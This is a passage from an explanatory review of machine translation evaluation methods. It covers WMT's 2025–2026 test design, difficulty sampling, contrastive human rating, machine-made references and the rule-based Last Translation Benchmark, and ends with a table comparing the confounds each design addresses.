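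Restricting test sets to source-original sentences removes the higher human scores that target-original sentences received, but it also makes every reference a translation. Without references originally written in the target language, developers can no longer use BLEU to detect the fluency gains from back-translation, and need paraphrased references or human ratings instead.

The rule also raises costs, because each source language needs its own texts. English is the cheapest source, since translators can put one English text into many languages. In 2025, 28 of WMT's 31 language pairs started from English, two from Czech and one from Japanese. None had English as the target, and none of the 23 pairs that WMT (2026) lists for the next round does either. WMT's main test no longer covers translation into English, the direction of the 2018 parity claim, though the rule may not be the only reason.

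The table shows where the 2025 texts came from and whether the organisers selected them for difficulty.

| Domain | Source texts | Selected for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| News | Articles from February 2025; for English, opinion pieces only | Yes |
| Social | Threads from the social network Mastodon, with screenshots; for Czech, messages that people had entered into a translation service | Yes |
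| Speech | YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, transcribed by software | Yes |
| Literary | Two chapters of an amateur English story from 2025; two Japanese stories from 1938 and 1942 | No |
| Education | Czech school exercises | No |
| Dialogue | English and Czech conversations between a user and an agent, for example about finding a restaurant | No |

Natural source text can have other faults. The speech transcripts contain recognition errors, which probably made speech the hardest domain. A low score there may therefore reflect errors by the transcription software as well as by the translation system. For Czech speech, the human translators worked from corrected transcripts, while the systems received the uncorrected transcripts and the videos. In the literary domain, all 85 English segments come from one story, so the results depend heavily on one writer's style.

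The dialogue domain may not fully follow the rule. The English and Czech sets both have 26 documents and 52 segments, which suggests they contain the same conversations. If so, at least one version is a translation.

### Harder source text

Strong systems now score so close to the top of the scale on ordinary text that a test may not distinguish between them. In 2025, WMT's organisers therefore selected the hardest documents using sentinel-src-25, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over the document, kept the hardest documents and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90% and then kept about a third of the rest.

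Averaging paragraph scores favours documents that are hard throughout. If a higher score means harder text, a document with paragraphs that score 9, 2 and 1 averages 4 and ranks below a one-paragraph document that scores 5, even though the first document contains the hardest paragraph.

A learned difficulty score can introduce its own bias. The model learned from the quality of earlier translations, so it may pick text that older systems translated badly. It also gives one score for all target languages, although *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* found that most of what makes a text hard depends on the system and the target language. An English passage may be much harder to translate into Japanese than into Icelandic. Harder text is also harder for human translators, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that good references were especially hard to get that year. The organisers could test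 for bias in the ranking by also rating a random sample from the same pool.

*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same language-model judge to score 22 systems on several tests, so results on ordinary and harder text can be compared. The table gives the results for English to Chinese, with the last column calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Test | Average score | Gap between best and worst system | Gap between best and tenth-best system |
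|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 93.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| WMT 2025 | 87.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| HardMTBench | 87.9 | 14.4 | 3.1 |

The WMT 2025 test nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst systems, mostly because weak systems scored lower, but it hardly separated the top ten. The top systems may be almost equal in quality, or the judge may not be able to tell them apart.

HardMTBench separated the top ten better. Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge about 80,000 Chinese-English sentence pairs from 12 fields, such as law and medicine, and calculated

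H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

where D is the domain knowledge a pair requires, F is its translation difficulty and T is its density of technical terms. They kept the 10,000 hardest pairs, with a quota for each field.

They then used every pair in both directions, as WMT did before 2019. No pair can be source-original in both directions, so at least half of the 20,000 test items have a translated source text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the systems tested. If Gemini misinterprets a sentence, it may rate the sentence as easy and so exclude it from the test, which would favour Gemini.

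### Planning a human evaluation

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* and Graham and colleagues each end with a checklist. Combined, they give the following procedure:

1. Choose source-original texts, and limit the conclusions to the language pair and kind of text tested.
2. Recruit professional translators.
3. Check that raters are paying attention. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words of some translations, leaving only the first and last 10% in order. They replaced a rater who did poorly on these items.
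4. Show sentences in their original order, with the surrounding document.
5. Decide the smallest difference worth detecting, and calculate how many distinct translations are needed to detect it.
6. Rate fluency as well as adequacy.
7. Report the number of distinct translations separately from the number of ratings, and use the first in the significance test.

The two checklists differ on step 2. Graham and colleagues accept any raters if they agree closely with one another or if the method has given repeatable results, as direct assessment has with crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues later compared crowd workers with professional annotators, and their results favour professionals.

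For step 5, the table gives the smallest sample in Graham and colleagues' power calculations that had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The first column is the probability that the better system's translation scores lower (0.5 means a tie).

| Probability | Distinct translations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 165 |
| 0.42 | 220 |
| 0.44 | 385 |
| 0.46 | 825 |
| 0.47 | 1,485 |
| 0.48 | More than 2,970 |

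Steps 4 and 5 draw on the same budget. Rating whole documents gives raters the most context but produces few ratings. With 55 documents and a true value of 0.47, the test would detect the difference only about 8% of the time. Graham and colleagues therefore recommend rating individual sentences in the context of their document.

WMT's longer segments cause a similar problem. Excluding dialogue, the 2025 English source text had 332 segments, averaging about 95 to 145 words. With 330 items, the chance of detecting a difference is about 76% at 0.44 but only 27% at 0.47. These figures are rough, because a long segment gives a rater more to judge than a sentence. A test that compares systems segment by segment would also be more sensitive.

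The procedure removes reference bias from human scores if the raters work from the source text, but the raters' own preferences still affect the scores. The evidence for some of the steps is also narrow, because the experiments in *A Set of Recommendations* used at most five raters per question and covered only Chinese-to-English news.

### Rating several translations side by side

WMT had 60 systems to evaluate in 2025 and could not afford human ratings for all of them, so its organisers used automatic metrics to choose which ones people would rate. This could eliminate a good system before anyone had read its output. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system in 2026, though WMT reserved the right to leave out broken ones. WMT also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

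To make this affordable, the organisers planned contrastive rating, in which an annotator sees several translations of a document at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) develops and tests such a protocol. The protocol keeps ESA's error marking and overall scores, but the scores go up in steps of five and the instructions define each band. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means the translation would need substantial revision.

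Professional translators used the protocol to rate ten Japanese translations, one of them human, of 97 English segments from WMT's 2025 test. In the table, disagreement is the average difference, in points out of 100, between two ratings of the same translation. Stability is the average rank correlation between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement of annotators with themselves | Stability |
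|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Showing three translations took 31% less time than showing one and gave the best agreement between annotators. Part of the improvement over ordinary ESA comes from clearer instructions. In a smaller test with one translation on screen, the new instructions reduced disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points but added about 16 seconds per segment.

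Side-by-side rating could bring back a form of reference bias, because annotators can treat the neighbouring translations as informal references. If two literal translations appear next to a freer one, an annotator might mark the freer one down for being different. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by comparing scores for the same translation next to similar and dissimilar neighbours. Similar neighbours changed its score by between −1.1 and +0.4 points, so there was no sign of a penalty for unusual wording. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score slightly but consistently.

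The human translation's score and rank changed more than these small effects would suggest. With one translation on screen, it ranked fifth of ten, at 75.5 points against 80.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three, it ranked third, at 81.3 against 83.2. In WMT's official 2025 ranking, the human reference for this language pair was alone in first place. The experiment used only part of the official test and different annotators, so the protocol may not explain the whole difference. Still, the rank of a human translation can change even when all the raters work from the source text.

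WMT's second change was dynamic sampling, in which annotators see weaker systems less and less often as ratings come in. This concentrates the ratings on the systems that are hardest to tell apart, but a system with unlucky early ratings gets fewer chances to recover. The leading systems will also appear next to other strong systems more often, which could lower their scores slightly and make their lead over the weaker systems look smaller. *Pearmut*, the paper on the rating tool that WMT chose, lists the organisers' report on the 2026 round as forthcoming.

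### References made with machines, and no references

WMT also changed its references in 2026. It encouraged translators to post-edit machine translations, and many language pairs were to have no human reference. According to the page for that year's metrics contest, any references would be machine translations corrected by people, selected and reviewed by programs, or both.

Post-editing costs less than translating from scratch, but much of the machine's wording remains in the result. A metric that counts shared words will therefore tend to give higher scores to the system that produced the draft and to others that translate like it.

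*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built references entirely by machine for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no references with human involvement. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them with several prompts. Three reference-free metrics scored every candidate, and a program picked one translation per document. GPT-5.5 then corrected the weakest of these.

The first version of the selection program chose some text in the wrong language. A language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations. Nine were Indonesian texts that the detector had mistaken for Malay, but most of the other flags were correct. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a language with more training data higher than a correct translation.

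Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a penalty from the score of each candidate c that the detector labelled as the wrong language:

F(c) = z(c) − 3p(c)

Here z(c) is the candidate's metric score, in standard deviations above the average for that document, and p(c) is the detector's confidence. Suppose a Russian candidate has a z of 1.5 and a correct Kazakh candidate has 1.2. If the detector is 90% sure that the first is Russian, the Russian candidate's score falls to 1.5 − 2.7 = −1.2, and the Kazakh candidate is chosen. With the penalty in place, the detector found no wrong-language documents among the final choices.

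The final references still varied in quality. WMT's annotators rated them about as highly as the strongest systems where the program had chosen a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points lower elsewhere. The method replaces the style of any one human translator with the styles of the chosen models and the biases of the metric. The final program relied almost entirely on MetricX, so a system tuned on MetricX may resemble these references for reasons unrelated to quality.

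Dropping the reference removes reference bias, but automatic scoring must then rely on reference-free metrics, which are weak in languages with little training data. The human ranking also includes no human translation, so it cannot show how the systems compare with human translators.

Each text in WMT's 2026 evaluation came with instructions, such as a formal tone or a list of required terms, and ignoring them counted as an error. The instructions partly substitute for a reference because they tell raters which of several acceptable styles to expect. However, the score then partly measures how well a system follows instructions.

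### Rules in place of a reference

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) evaluated translations using specific checks for each sentence instead of comparison with a reference. Their Last Translation Benchmark contains text, images, audio and video that contributors chose because leading systems translate them badly. One English-to-Czech example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman, but these nurses must be men, so the contributor specified that the translation should not use *sestra* or a similar word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it and failed. The contributor's own version, with *zdravotníci* ("health workers"), passed.

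Each contributor writes a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules. The website runs up to ten systems on the source text, and a language model checks every output against the rules. The contributor can submit the example only if their own translation passes and at most about two of the ten systems pass. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews it. The September 2026 release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each. About 73% of the examples are translations into English, a direction WMT's main test no longer covers.

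A system's score is the percentage of examples in which its translation passes every rule. The table gives scores on a subset of 911 text examples, with Gemma 4 checking the translations against the rules. The next column shows Gemma 4's scores when it judged overall quality without the rules. The last two columns show human ratings of a sample of the translations from 0 to 100, first without and then with the rules in view.

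| Translation | Passes all rules | Gemma 4 as a general judge | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's translation | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | not rated | not rated |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

As a general judge, Gemma 4 scored three of the four machine translations above the human one. With the rules, it put the human translation far ahead, as the human raters did. A judge that does not notice the nurses are men will also miss the mistake in a translation, but it can easily check for a forbidden word. The rules also made judges agree more. Rankings from different checking models had an average τ of 0.87, against 0.72 when the same kind of models acted as general judges. Gemma 4's tendency to rank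 its own translations higher than other judges ranked them fell from 27.7% to 9.0%.

The rules remove most reference bias, because a translation can use any wording that meets them. But they cover only the difficulty the contributor had in mind, so a translation can pass and still have errors elsewhere. The human translation's lead also depends partly on accepting the contributor's view of what matters. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4.4 points when raters did not see the rules and 22.7 points when they did.

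The scores are low partly because of how the examples were chosen. If at most two of ten systems can pass an example, those ten systems will average no more than about 20%. The examples were not chosen this way for systems that contributors did not see, so comparing those systems with the ones on the website is not quite fair. Some examples are also artificial, such as an English sentence without vowels that the system must translate into German without vowels. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate typical translation quality. It helps find what the best systems still get wrong, but it does not show how often an ordinary user will meet such errors.

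### Confounds compared across designs

The table lists the effect of each design on the main confounds. A dash means that the design has little or no effect.

| Design | Translated source text | Likeness to one reference | Bias of a metric or judge | Difficulty separating strong systems | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original text | Removes | — | — | — | No natural reference; new texts for each source language |
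| Difficulty sampling | — | May worsen, if references suffer | Adds the difficulty model's bias | Little gain among the top ten in one test | Needs a large pool of text and manual checks |
| Professional raters who see the source and its context | — | Removes from human scores | Removes from human scores | Reduces, with enough distinct translations | Expensive, so samples may be small |
| Contrastive rating of every system | — | Removes from human scores; neighbours have small effects | Removes metrics from the choice of systems | Reduces, by focusing ratings on strong systems | Less precise scores for weak systems |
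| Post-edited references | — | Adds likeness to the drafting system | — | — | Cheap, but keeps machine wording |
| Machine-made references | — | Replaces a translator's style with a model's | Adds the selecting metric's bias | — | Uneven quality across languages |
| No reference | — | Removes | Automatic scores depend more on it | — | No human translation to compare with |
| Verification rules | Not controlled | Mostly removes | Reduces | Reduces | Does not represent ordinary text |
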